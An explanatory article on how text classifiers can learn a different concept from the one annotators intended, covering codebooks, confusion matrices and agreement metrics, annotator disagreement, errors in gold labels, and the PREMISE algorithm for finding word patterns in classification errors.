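# Finding out how a text classifier misunderstands a label

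## What a label means to its annotators and to a classifier

Text classification sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. A political scientist may use it to find every report of a protest in a newspaper archive, and a social media company may use it to find comments that contain hate speech. The name of each category is a label, and the program that assigns labels is a classifier. Researchers judge a classifier mostly by how often its labels match the ones people gave to the same texts. A classifier can score well and still follow a different rule from the one people used, if the two rules give the same answer on most of the test texts. The difference matters when the mix of texts changes, or when someone draws conclusions from the labels.

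Annotators are people who label texts by hand. In most projects they work from a codebook, a document that defines each label and explains how to apply it. The label they give a text becomes its gold label, the standard for scoring the classifier. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) recommends that each codebook entry contain the label, a short definition, clarifications of what falls inside and outside it, and, where useful, examples of both. One codebook studied in the paper, for a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, but normally neither group may be a state force. Students fighting the police therefore fall under "violent political demonstration". An annotation convention is a rule like this one, which annotators follow but the label's name does not state.

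### Two definitions of "protest"

A later paper, *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), uses a distinction from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. "Protest" as any English speaker understands it is a background concept, with several senses and vague boundaries. A codebook turns it into a systematized concept by stating the conditions something must meet to count as a protest. The same background concept can be systematized in several ways.

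Two data projects did this with protest. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), run by Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, collects data on political crowds in the United States. CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) is a scheme for coding political events in news reports. Its codebook, hosted by Parus Analytics, has a separate category for protest.

| | CCC (2021–2024 guidelines) | CAMEO, category 14 |
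|---|---|---|
| Gathering in support of a person or policy | In scope | Out; belongs elsewhere, potentially under diplomatic cooperation |
| Labour strike | In scope until the end of March 2023, then out | In, code 143 |
| Hunger strike | No mention | In, code 142 |
| Online event | In scope | No mention |
| Violence by participants | Out if harming people is the main purpose; property damage stays in | In, code 145, unless causing casualties is the main purpose |

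The first column needs a qualification because the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* use "protest" in two senses. The word is shorthand for everything the project covers, but a separate field for event type distinguishes protests from rallies. A researcher who treats the whole dataset as protests, without filtering by event type, will therefore include rallies for candidates. CAMEO's code 141 covers people who rally against a policy or a leader. Only the purpose of the gathering distinguishes them from the supporters whom CAMEO leaves out, so the word "rally" is not enough to decide whether the code applies.

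The same sentence can thus have two correct labels. Halterman and Keith give the example "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses", whose gold label depends on which project's definition the annotators use. They add that no definition is more accurate than another, since each serves a different purpose. A classifier's label for that sentence is therefore right or wrong only under a particular definition.

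### Where a classifier gets its concept

A fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled examples. Its developers usually start with a language model, a network that has already learned patterns of word use from a large body of text. They then train it further on texts paired with gold labels, adjusting its internal weights until its output matches the labels. Developers don't ordinarily train the classifier on the codebook itself, so the codebook affects it only through the annotators' decisions. As a result, the classifier can't learn a convention that no training example illustrates. It can learn any regularity that helps predict the gold labels, including regularities in the annotators' mistakes.

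Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, give a clear example from a related task, classifying scanned pages. The RVL-CDIP benchmark holds 400,000 pages from tobacco litigation in 16 categories, which its creators did not define when they released it. Some of the pages are placeholders stating that the image is not available online. Of 494 pages with that phrase, 375 are labelled "advertisement", for no reason connected with their content. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with a different gold label. These pages belong to no category under the definitions that Larson and Leach later wrote.

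A prompted classifier is a language model that receives instructions and a text and writes out a label, without being trained on the task. Its concept of the label can come from the label's name, a definition in the instructions, and what the model learned about the word in earlier training. Halterman and Keith sort the definitions that researchers supply into the bare name ("Is this a protest?"), a dictionary entry, and a stipulative definition, which sets out a meaning for one project. For example, ACLED, a dataset on armed conflict and protest, stipulates that a protest is an in-person public demonstration by three or more people who do not themselves use violence. If the instructions give only the bare name, the model relies on earlier training for everything the name leaves open. A human annotator in a pilot round would ask whether labour strikes count, but a language model will usually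 produce a plausible label without indicating that the definition is unclear. Halterman and Keith call this failing silently.

A model given a full definition of a label may still not follow it. In 2024, Halterman and Keith gave Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model of that period, the codebook for political party manifestos. The model labelled a sentence in favour of more education funding as support for welfare, with the education label in brackets as an alternative, although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education. A single output like this could be a slip, but tests in which label names and definitions conflict can show whether a model regularly departs from the definitions.

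### Intended and learned concepts as sets

For a label such as "protest", the intended concept, H (for human), is the set of texts that belong under the label by the rule the annotators meant to apply. The learned concept, M (for model), is the set of texts to which the classifier gives the label. Both sets are drawn from all the texts the classifier might have to label. A rule in words, such as "public gatherings against a target", describes such a set. The classifier makes two kinds of error. It misses texts that are in H but not in M, and it wrongly adds texts that are in M but not in H. When there are many labels, each has its own H and M, and a text missed under one label is wrongly added to another.

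M is too narrow when it lies inside H but leaves part of it out, as when a classifier meant to follow CAMEO's definition finds demonstrations but not strikes. It is too broad when it contains all of H and more, such as rallies in support of a president. A classifier can make both kinds of error on one label by omitting strikes and adding rallies.

M can also follow a different feature that usually coincides with H. Suppose that most protest reports in an archive mention the police. A classifier that responds to mentions of the police will find most protests, but it will miss those that don't mention the police and wrongly include some drug raids. Slightly widening or narrowing the definition of protest would not describe this M, because it follows mentions of the police rather than any version of that definition. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, gives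 the usual name for this, shortcut learning, which means relying on decision rules that work on the benchmark but fail when the data change. In the tobacco benchmark, 92% of the pages carry identification codes stamped during the litigation, and the codes correlate with the categories. Larson and Leach built a classifier that received only features of the codes. It reached 69% accuracy, while guessing among 16 equally common categories would give about 6%. When they erased the codes from the test pages, BERT and RoBERTa, two text models trained on the benchmark, lost 1.4 and 1.8 points of accuracy. Most of the models that had never trained on the benchmark became slightly more accurate, so erasing the codes had not made the pages harder to classify.

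Gold labels are only a record of H on a limited number of texts, and that record can be wrong in a consistent direction. Larson and Leach's team reviewed every page and found that about 31% of the "letter" labels were wrong. Of the mislabelled pages they could assign to a better category, 84% were memos. LayoutLMv3, a strong classifier trained on the original labels, gave the old label to 76% of the relabelled test pages and the corrected one to 16%. Under the original gold labels, the 76% had counted as correct. Even the corrected labels are a reconstruction of H, because Larson and Leach's definitions describe what each category contains in the collection, and they did not try to recover what its creators had meant.

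### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

In an invented example, a project adopts CAMEO's rule and has 1,000 news reports, of which 200 describe protests and 800 do not. Forty of the protests are labour strikes, and 40 of the other reports describe rallies in support of a politician. Classifier A misses all the strikes and labels everything else correctly. Classifier B labels all the supportive rallies as protests and makes no other errors. Classifier C misses 20 protests and labels 20 other reports as protests, with no pattern in either group.

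| | A: misses strikes | B: adds supportive rallies | C: scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests found (true positives, TP) | 160 | 200 | 180 |
| Protests missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Others added (false positives, FP) | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Others left out (true negatives, TN) | 800 | 760 | 780 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
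| F1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The four counts at the top of each column form a confusion matrix, a table of gold labels against the classifier's labels. With more than two labels it has a row and a column for each, so that a reader can see, say, how many letters the classifier called memos. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, (TP + TN) / 1,000 here. Precision is the share of the classifier's protests that really are protests, TP / (TP + FP), which for B is 200 / 240. Recall is the share of the real protests that it found, TP / (TP + FN), which for A is 160 / 200. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

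F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For A this gives 2 × 1.00 × 0.80 / 1.80, or about 0.89. For B it gives about 0.91.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. A program that answered "not a protest" every time would be 80% accurate on these reports. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect from two labellers who use each label as often as these two do but otherwise at random, then

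κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For A, the gold labels contain 20% protests and the classifier's labels 16%, so pₑ = 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.704, and κ = (0.96 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.86. The program that always predicts no has a kappa of zero. Researchers also use kappa to measure agreement between annotators, and Fleiss's kappa handles more than two. Larson and Leach report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74 on a sample of their pages, which is substantial agreement but still leaves real disagreement. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), an author checked a language model's diagnoses of 34 test results and kept 27. Raw agreement was 79% and kappa was 0.67.

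A and B have opposite misconceptions. A misconception is a describable difference between M and H that causes repeated errors of one kind; the word implies nothing about beliefs inside the classifier. C has only scattered errors, not a misconception, and its scores are between those of A and B or equal to them. The cases differ in where the errors fall. A misses all 40 strikes and none of the other 160 protests, while C misses about one in ten protests of every kind, including perhaps four of the strikes. Nobody can predict C's next mistake, but someone who knows A's misconception can predict its answer on the next strike report.

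These errors also have different practical effects. Suppose a general strike raises the number of strikes among the 200 protests to 120. A's accuracy drops to 88% and its recall to 0.40, while B's scores don't change. In an election season with 160 supportive rallies among the other 800 reports, B's accuracy drops to 84% and A is unaffected. A also undercounts protests, while B overcounts them. On the original reports, A labels 16% as protests and B labels 24%, when the true share is 20%. C labels exactly 20%, because it misses as many protests as it wrongly adds.

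To correct the counts, Halterman and Keith recommend labelling a random sample by hand, measuring the classifier's average error on it and subtracting that error from the estimate for the whole collection. On average this would bring A's 16% back to 20%, but every strike report would still have the wrong label. The correction also assumes that the hand labels follow a complete codebook. In their simulations, where the codebook did not specify whether violent events count as protests, the corrected estimate of the effect of protests on voting stayed biased however accurate the classifier was.

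Some mismatches come from wrong gold labels rather than from M. Halterman and Keith reviewed 50 of Mistral-7B's answers on CCC news reports. They attributed 26% to the model's mistakes of meaning or reasoning, and judged the gold label to be wrong in another 10%. A list of errors used to find a misconception will therefore include some annotator mistakes.

### Why a correct answer does not reveal the rule

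In a hypothetical news report, nurses marched on a health ministry to demand safer staffing while police looked on. The report counts as a protest under CAMEO's rule. It also counts under a rule that includes every political gathering, a rule based only on the word "marched", and a rule based only on the presence of police. A classifier that labels the report "protest" could be following any of these four rules. Telling any two of them apart requires a report that they label differently.

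A's 960 correct answers, on their own, are also equally good evidence for A's rule and for CAMEO's, because the two rules give the same label on those reports. The rules differ only on the 40 strikes. A tester who checks 50 reports drawn at random has about a one in eight chance of drawing no strikes, and would then see a perfect score from a classifier that never recognises one. A larger sample makes this less likely, but only if the collection contains strikes.

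When Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the Pakistan data, with the codebook included in every training example, its F1 (averaged over the labels, weighted by how often each occurs) rose from 0.53 to 0.82. M had clearly moved closer to H on reports like those in the evaluation set. But we can't tell from the higher score whether the model learned to apply the codebook's conditions or picked up other regularities in 20,978 labelled reports.

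## Establishing what the annotators meant

A classifier may disagree with a gold label because of a misconception, such as leaving out strikes that the codebook includes, but there are other possible causes. The annotator may have clicked the wrong label. The codebook may be incomplete. CAMEO's doesn't mention online events, so annotators have to decide for themselves how to label a virtual rally. Annotators may also know the rule but apply it differently in borderline cases. For example, CAMEO leaves out violence whose main purpose is to cause casualties, and two careful readers can disagree about what a crowd mainly wanted. Researchers use the term "human label variation" for cases where annotators choose different labels for valid reasons.

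A tester who blames the classifier for all of these disagreements will describe misconceptions that don't exist.

### Errors that begin in the codebook

Halterman and Keith divide labelling errors, whether by people or models, into two types. Operationalization errors are failures to apply the codebook's definition correctly, while conceptualization errors come from an incomplete definition. They define an expert annotator as someone who never makes operationalization errors, and argue that even this annotator will give wrong labels if the codebook omits a condition that matters to the project.

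In one simulation of protests and voting, an expert can follow the codebook correctly and still label a riot as a protest, because the codebook doesn't mention violence. Only 5% of the simulated events are violent, but with the other rates chosen for the simulation, they make up about a quarter of everything labelled "protest".

Halterman and Keith propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete enough. First, it should cover every aspect that specialists consider relevant to whether a text belongs in the category and that could affect the results. Second, two experts who work separately, using only the codebook, should agree almost perfectly. Agreement alone is the weaker test, because two experts with the same training may fill a gap in the same way without noticing it. Adding detail also has a drawback, since language models tend to follow long instructions less reliably.

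A codebook can also fail because its categories overlap. The European Union requires online platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database under one of 17 categories. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to match passages from 31 services' terms and conditions to these categories. One of the researchers, who had no formal legal training, labelled 75 of the passages without seeing the model's answers. Against those labels, the model had a precision of 0.298 and a recall of 0.425. Its accuracy was 94%, but only because most categories don't apply to most passages.

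Ranucci and colleagues give three possible explanations for the low scores: the categories are indeterminate, the model made errors, or the single annotator was unreliable. Their design can't separate these, because measuring agreement requires more than one annotator. Their best evidence is the category list, which shows that the categories overlap. The catch-all "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories for nudity and age-specific restrictions, and "Protection of minors" also covers age restrictions. Anything the terms prohibit also fits the catch-all, so two labels can both be true, with no rule for choosing between them. This overlap exists regardless of what the model did, but nobody knows how many of the disagreements it caused.

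### A procedure for telling the causes apart

The procedure begins with blind re-annotation. The tester mixes texts the classifier got wrong with texts it got right, removes the gold labels and the classifier's labels, and gives the texts and the codebook to at least two new annotators. Including the "correct" texts keeps the annotators from assuming that every text is disputed. It can also show where the classifier has learned the gold labels' mistakes, as happened with the tobacco pages.

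Asking more language models is a poor substitute for asking new annotators. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that models generally agreed with one another about emotions more than human annotators did, but models with similar training may agree because they make the same mistake.

The form should have separate answers for "no label applies" and "I can't tell", and a blank should count as neither. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three annotators' emotion labels for 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One annotator had labelled only 184 of them. Their agreement with one of the others, measured as F1 averaged over the emotions, was 0.08 on the whole book and 0.39 on the 184 passages. Much of the apparent disagreement came from missing data. The 184 passages also seem to have been easier,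 since the other two annotators agreed more on them.

Annotators should also write a reason for each label. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of using these reasons on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a second sentence true, makes it false or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and gave a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

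In one item, the premise says newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second sentence says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text mentions cents rather than dollars, but later rejected that reason. The label is an error under the researchers' rule, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. A project therefore needs to decide beforehand whose review determines whether a label is an error.

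Annotators identified at least one error of their own in 188 of the 500 items. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed the labels that annotators had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they instead removed the labels that an annotator's colleagues had not endorsed. Some of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because that step removes labels that people disagree about. Real variation remained after annotators checked their own labels, with an average of 1.50 different labels per item, down from 1.76. The error rate is probably not typical of other datasets, because the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

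Next, the tester measures agreement for each pair of labels, because a single kappa can't show which labels people confuse. Öhman and colleagues use a ratio called lift. For labels a and b,

lift(a, b) = P(annotator 2 gives b, when annotator 1 gives a) / P(annotator 2 gives b)

In the Hemingway data, when one annotator chose anger, another chose disgust 2.41 times as often as usual (a lift of 2.41, where 1 means no association). The lift for fear and anticipation was 1.52. Annotators could give a passage up to three emotions, but each of these two people combined fear with anticipation less often than expected by chance. They seem to have treated fear and anticipation as alternative readings of a passage rather than as emotions present together.

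The tester can calculate the same ratio between the classifier and the annotators. If the classifier confuses two labels that annotators keep apart, a misconception is likely. If annotators confuse them too, the tester should first compare the two codebook entries.

Finally, someone who did not label the texts uses the codebook to settle the remaining disputes. The adjudicator looks for the line that supports each reason, without knowing which label came from the classifier. If no line settles the case, the project team has to write a new rule and relabel every text it affects, including texts on which everyone had agreed. The results usually point to one of the causes, though a text can have more than one.

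| Cause | New blind labels | Reasons, checked against the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception | Match the gold label | A stated condition supports the gold label |
| Annotation mistake | Agree with one another against the gold label | A stated condition rules out the gold label |
| Incomplete codebook | Split, or agree on an unwritten rule | Annotators supply conditions that the codebook lacks |
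| Boundary on which annotators differ | Split, often with the same people on each side | Annotators cite the same condition but judge it differently |

### How often the gold label is at fault

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, looked at texts that every one of their classifiers got wrong. They trained five classifiers, all using BERT's representation of the text, to separate positive from negative reviews. From each of three datasets they drew 60 reviews that all five had misclassified. Four people assessed each review, two with a background in computer science and two in linguistics. They decided whether the model or the human label was wrong, and chose a reason.

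The evaluators blamed the gold label for 33% of the Amazon product reviews, and for 16.7% and 6.7% in two sets of film reviews. They blamed the model for half of the Amazon cases, 65% in one film set and almost 80% in the other. Many of the product reviews gave equal weight to praise and complaints. Neither "positive" nor "negative" obviously applies to such reviews unless a codebook specifies how to label them. Sarcasm was a common problem in the film reviews but almost absent from the product reviews.

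These figures apply only to the hardest errors, and the evaluation was not blind, since the form identified which label was the human's and which was the model's. De Andrade and colleagues also took the gold labels for the Amazon reviews from customers' star ratings. In one review labeled positive, the customer writes that a rope "completely broke off after a couple of months". The customer may have clicked the wrong number of stars, or may have liked the rope anyway. A star rating records the customer's overall verdict, while the evaluators were judging the sentiment of the text, so some of the gold labels counted as mistakes may be accurate records of that verdict.

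The same problem affects GoEmotions, a widely used dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions plus "neutral". Three or five raters read each comment. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reproduces figures showing that at least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, asked its workers whether the original labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and reported strong errors in 308. The company has a commercial interest in finding errors, and its workers could see the original labels when they judged them.

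In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), evaluators compared GPT-4's labels for GoEmotions comments with the original human labels and cast 66.4% of their votes for GPT-4's. This is a good reason to distrust a low score against the human labels, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had learned what the original raters meant, because the evaluators applied their own sense of each emotion.

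Some tools find possible errors in gold labels by listing texts on which a classifier gives the gold label a low probability throughout training. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, tested this measure on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. The probability was lower where fewer annotators had agreed with the majority, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. The list will therefore include both mistakes and posts that people read differently. A project can use it to choose texts to re-annotate, but shouldn't use it to decide which labels to change.

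### Boundaries that annotators place differently

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each one as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied where these annotators disagreed. In the test set, the annotators disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of those (42.6%), every vote was for either hate speech or offensive. The boundary between these two labels is a major source of disagreement, though most of the disputed posts had at least one vote for normal.

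The researchers trained three versions of BERT. The first learned from the majority label. The second learned from the proportions of votes, so a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to produce its answer.

| Measured against the majority label | Majority label | Vote proportions | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
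| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

None of the training methods closed the gap. The model with separate outputs was less confident in its boundary errors, but also less accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging its outputs may have discarded the minority views it had learned. An accuracy of 58% on disputed posts is also not far below the annotators' own rate. When they split two to one, only 67% of their votes match the gold label.

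To test whether careless reading explained the disagreements, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words annotators had marked. They measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of words both marked by the number either marked. Among pairs who chose different labels at the hate/offensive boundary, 58.2% had an overlap of at least half, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed on the label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

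This makes inattention an unlikely explanation for most of the disputes, but it is weaker evidence that annotators have different thresholds for hate. If a short post contains one slur, nearly everyone will mark it, including someone who has misunderstood the codebook. With three annotators per post and no second round, a two-to-one split could still be one person's mistake.

Repeated judgments can help separate these possibilities. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with several sources of error. For annotator i, text j and occasion t, the tendency to give the correct label is

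Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the text's true label, βⱼ for its difficulty, ρᵢ for the annotator's stable habits, and σᵢⱼₜ for circumstances such as tiredness. A higher Y* means a higher probability of a correct label. Where annotators may have different but defensible interpretations, the model replaces μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is annotator i's stable departure from the shared reading of text j.

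Chew and colleagues applied this framework to the VariErr data and found that the apparent main source of error depended on how they defined an error. When they defined it as a label that differed from the consensus, differences between texts were the largest source of variation (a standard deviation of 0.74, against 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions). When they defined it as a label that its own annotator later rejected, differences between annotators were the largest source (1.19, against 0.05 for texts).

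They also modelled which annotators accepted whose labels, and concluded that VariErr fits individual truths better than a single shared one. That seems too strong, because by their own criterion, individual truths should make the variance between labellers, and between pairs of people, much larger than the variance between texts. The estimated variance was 0.02 between labellers, 0.23 between pairs and 0.94 between texts. The variance between judges was also large, at 1.16, but that may only mean that some people accept reasons more readily than others. There were only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues note that pairs may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

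GoEmotions has more raters, which makes individual habits easier to see. Öhman and colleagues compared each rater with others who had read the same comments. Some raters consistently chose more emotions than the others. After the researchers adjusted for this, raters still differed in how often they combined particular pairs of labels, which a single strictness score per rater would not capture. For example, a rater might often combine anger with annoyance but keep joy and excitement apart.

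How well people agree on the same emotion label can vary between studies. Grief and nervousness had the lowest agreement in *GoEmotions* (2020), but *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* found that grief was among the emotions with the highest agreement between human annotators.

A classifier can inherit these differences from its training data. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one network with a separate output for each of three emotion datasets, then ran all three outputs on the same texts. The output trained on the BRIGHTER dataset labelled 70.8% of its test texts as fearful, while the GoEmotions output labelled 7.6%. Yet the two ranked the texts from least to most fearful in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They differed mainly in their cut-offs, partly because fear is more common in one dataset's labels than in the other's. For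 surprise, the correlation between two of the outputs was only 0.33, so moving the cut-off could not make them agree.

### Whether a contested label has one intended concept

If annotators used different rules, a dataset may not have a single intended concept, and a majority vote doesn't always produce one. Suppose one annotator calls a post hateful if it attacks a group, a second if it contains a slur, and a third if it contains a threat. The majority label will be "hateful" whenever a post has at least two of these features, which is a rule none of them applied. But if the annotators differ only in how severe a post must be to count as hateful, the majority label follows the middle annotator's rule.

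That rule still changes if different people label different posts. If 60% of a large pool of annotators would call a post hateful and the other 40% would call it offensive, the chance that three annotators drawn at random produce a "hateful" majority is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. A classifier that always followed the pool's majority view would therefore disagree with the gold label on about 35% of such posts, even if it had no misconception about the label.

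A project can use its codebook to stipulate what a concept means. ACLED did so when it required three participants for a protest, and nobody needs to show that three is the true number. This works for new labels, but it can't recover what earlier annotators meant, so a project that writes a stricter rule today must relabel its old texts before using them to test a classifier.

Stipulation also suits some purposes better than others. A moderation team needs one rule, even a disputed one, to act on posts consistently. Muhumuza and colleagues would replace the choice between hateful and offensive with a graded scale of harm, but the team would still have to decide how much harm justifies removing a post. Someone who studies how readers perceive emotion has less use for a single rule, because the differences between readers are part of the subject. Halterman and Keith limit their argument to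 tasks in which a fully specified codebook gives each text one correct label, and they exclude subjective tasks. So the two views conflict mainly over which tasks have one correct label per text.

A tester can look for misconceptions without settling this. Careful annotators may still disagree about some texts after adjudication, and a difference from the gold label on those texts is weak evidence about the classifier. A misconception is a much more likely explanation for a difference on the remaining texts. In HateXplain, the BERT model trained on majority labels was wrong on about a fifth of the posts on which all three annotators had agreed, and those errors are the best place to start looking for misconceptions.

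## Finding patterns in the errors and putting them into words

After blind re-annotation, the tester has a list of texts that the classifier got wrong and whose gold labels can be trusted. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) calls errors with a common cause systematic, and errors without one, such as those caused by novel misspellings, random. A misconception produces systematic errors. To find the misconception, the tester has to work out what a group of errors has in common and describe it precisely enough that new texts could prove the description wrong.

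### The direction of confusion

Under the Pakistan codebook, fighting with the police normally counts as a "violent political demonstration" rather than a "riot". Suppose a classifier confuses the two labels 50 times. In 30 cases it labels a demonstration as a riot, and most of those reports describe students fighting the police. In the other 20 it labels a riot as a demonstration, and most of those reports describe supporters of rival parties fighting each other.

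The 30 reports suggest that the classifier counts the police as one of the two clashing groups that make a riot. The other 20 suggest that it treats any violence between party supporters as a demonstration. These are separate hypotheses about what the classifier learned, and they call for different changes. A tester who pooled all 50 reports would probably describe the pattern as "political violence", which fits both labels but doesn't explain either error.

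When a classifier labels texts of A as B, the tester can compare these errors with texts of A that the classifier labelled correctly. This can show which feature excludes a text from the classifier's learned concept of A. Comparing the same errors with correctly labelled texts of B can show which feature brings a text into its learned concept of B. The tester then repeats both comparisons for texts of B labelled as A.

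Raw error counts can mislead, because a common label has more chances to produce errors. For example, if a test set has 600 demonstrations and 100 riots, a classifier might label 30 demonstrations as riots and 20 riots as demonstrations. The first error has the higher count, but it affects only 5% of the demonstrations, while the second affects 20% of the riots.

In practice, confusion between two labels can run mostly in one direction. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, sorted products from the online shop Flipkart into 351 categories. Their improved classifier still put 71 items of "Western Wear" and 32 of "Ethnic Wear" under "Fusion Wear". Neither reverse error was among the five most frequent errors. This suggests that the classifier learned too broad a concept of fusion wear, although fusion wear mixes the other two styles by definition and some of the items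 could reasonably go under either label.

### PREMISE: word patterns that mark errors

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduces PREMISE, an algorithm that searches for combinations of words that are unusually common in a classifier's errors or in its correct answers. PREMISE needs only the texts and a record of which ones the classifier got right, so it works with any classifier.

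PREMISE treats each text as a set of words, ignoring their order, and divides the texts by whether the classifier labelled them correctly. A pattern is a condition on which words a text contains. The simplest pattern requires a single word. A conjunction requires several words together, such as "how" and "many". A pattern can also require exactly one word from a list of alternatives, such as "color", "colors" and "colour", so that variants of a word are treated as the same word. A pattern can combine these conditions, for example by requiring "what" and exactly one of those three variants.

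Hedderich and colleagues illustrate this with five questions, most of them about ducks. The classifier gets three wrong. Two of these contain "how many", and the third is "What are the ducks eating?" The combination "how many" occurs in none of the questions the classifier gets right, whereas "many" occurs in one of them, and "ducks" occurs in two questions it gets right and two it gets wrong.

In a large dataset thousands of patterns will look promising by chance. PREMISE chooses among them by minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it, counting the length of the model itself. Imagine sending a colleague the contents of n texts, when the colleague already knows which ones the classifier got wrong. If a word occurs in k of them, there are C(n, k) ways to choose those k texts, so stating which ones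 takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. The alternative is to send one list for the wrong predictions and another for the correct ones, which takes

log₂ C(n_wrong, k_wrong) + log₂ C(n_correct, k_correct)

bits. Two lists are much shorter than one if the word is concentrated in either group. The pattern earns its place if the saving is greater than the number of bits needed to state the pattern.

The invented classifier A misses all 40 strikes in 1,000 reports and labels the other 960 correctly. If the reports contain 5,000 different words, adding a one-word pattern takes about 30 bits under PREMISE's formulas, including about 12 to identify the word.

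| Word | Wrong predictions containing it | Correct predictions containing it | Bits, one list | Bits, two lists | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strike | 36 of 40 | 14 of 960 | 282 | 119 | 164 |
| Tuesday | 2 of 40 | 48 of 960 | 282 | 280 | 2 |
| demand | 30 of 40 | 120 of 960 | 605 | 547 | 58 |

"Strike" and "demand" both easily qualify as patterns, while "Tuesday" doesn't. But "demand" is misleading. In this example it occurs in three quarters of all protest reports, whether or not they concern strikes, and in no other reports. It is associated with errors only because A makes all its errors on protests. If the tester analyses the 200 protests alone, the saving for "demand" falls to about 3 bits, and it no longer qualifies. This is another reason to analyse each gold label separately.

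PREMISE can't try every possible set of patterns, so it starts with none and builds a set step by step. In each round it considers adding a word or a pair of words, extending an existing pattern, or merging two patterns, and makes the change that saves the most bits. It rejects a candidate unless the pattern's frequency differs significantly between the two groups (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.01), and stops when no change saves any bits. For the lists of alternatives, it considers only words with similar meanings according to a separate language resource.

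Hedderich and colleagues applied PREMISE to two systems that answer questions about pictures. The first, Visual7W, chose the right answer from four options 54% of the time, and PREMISE found 29 patterns associated with its errors. They included "how many", "what" with a word for colour, and "left" with "to", which point to trouble with counting, colours and positions. A decision tree trained on the same errors produced 4,309 patterns, too many to read. LXMERT, a newer system, also had trouble with counting, but PREMISE found no patterns for colour or position.

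Some patterns were associated with correct answers, and these exposed weaknesses in the dataset. Visual7W did well on questions about who took a photo, because the answer was nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions containing "clock" and "time", where the expected answer was usually a placeholder for words outside its vocabulary. High accuracy on these questions is weak evidence that the system can recognise a photographer or read a clock.

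Their other case study used a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations. Its F1 was 0.93 on the news texts it was developed for and 0.61 on OntoNotes, a more varied collection. PREMISE found 190 patterns. One was "Wall" appearing with "Street", which is labelled under different conventions in the two datasets. Others were names such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", which came from Bible passages that nobody had labelled. The lower score therefore reflected differences in annotation as well as the program's mistakes. When the researchers trained the program further on 240 sentences containing the top patterns, its F1 rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after training on randomly chosen sentences.

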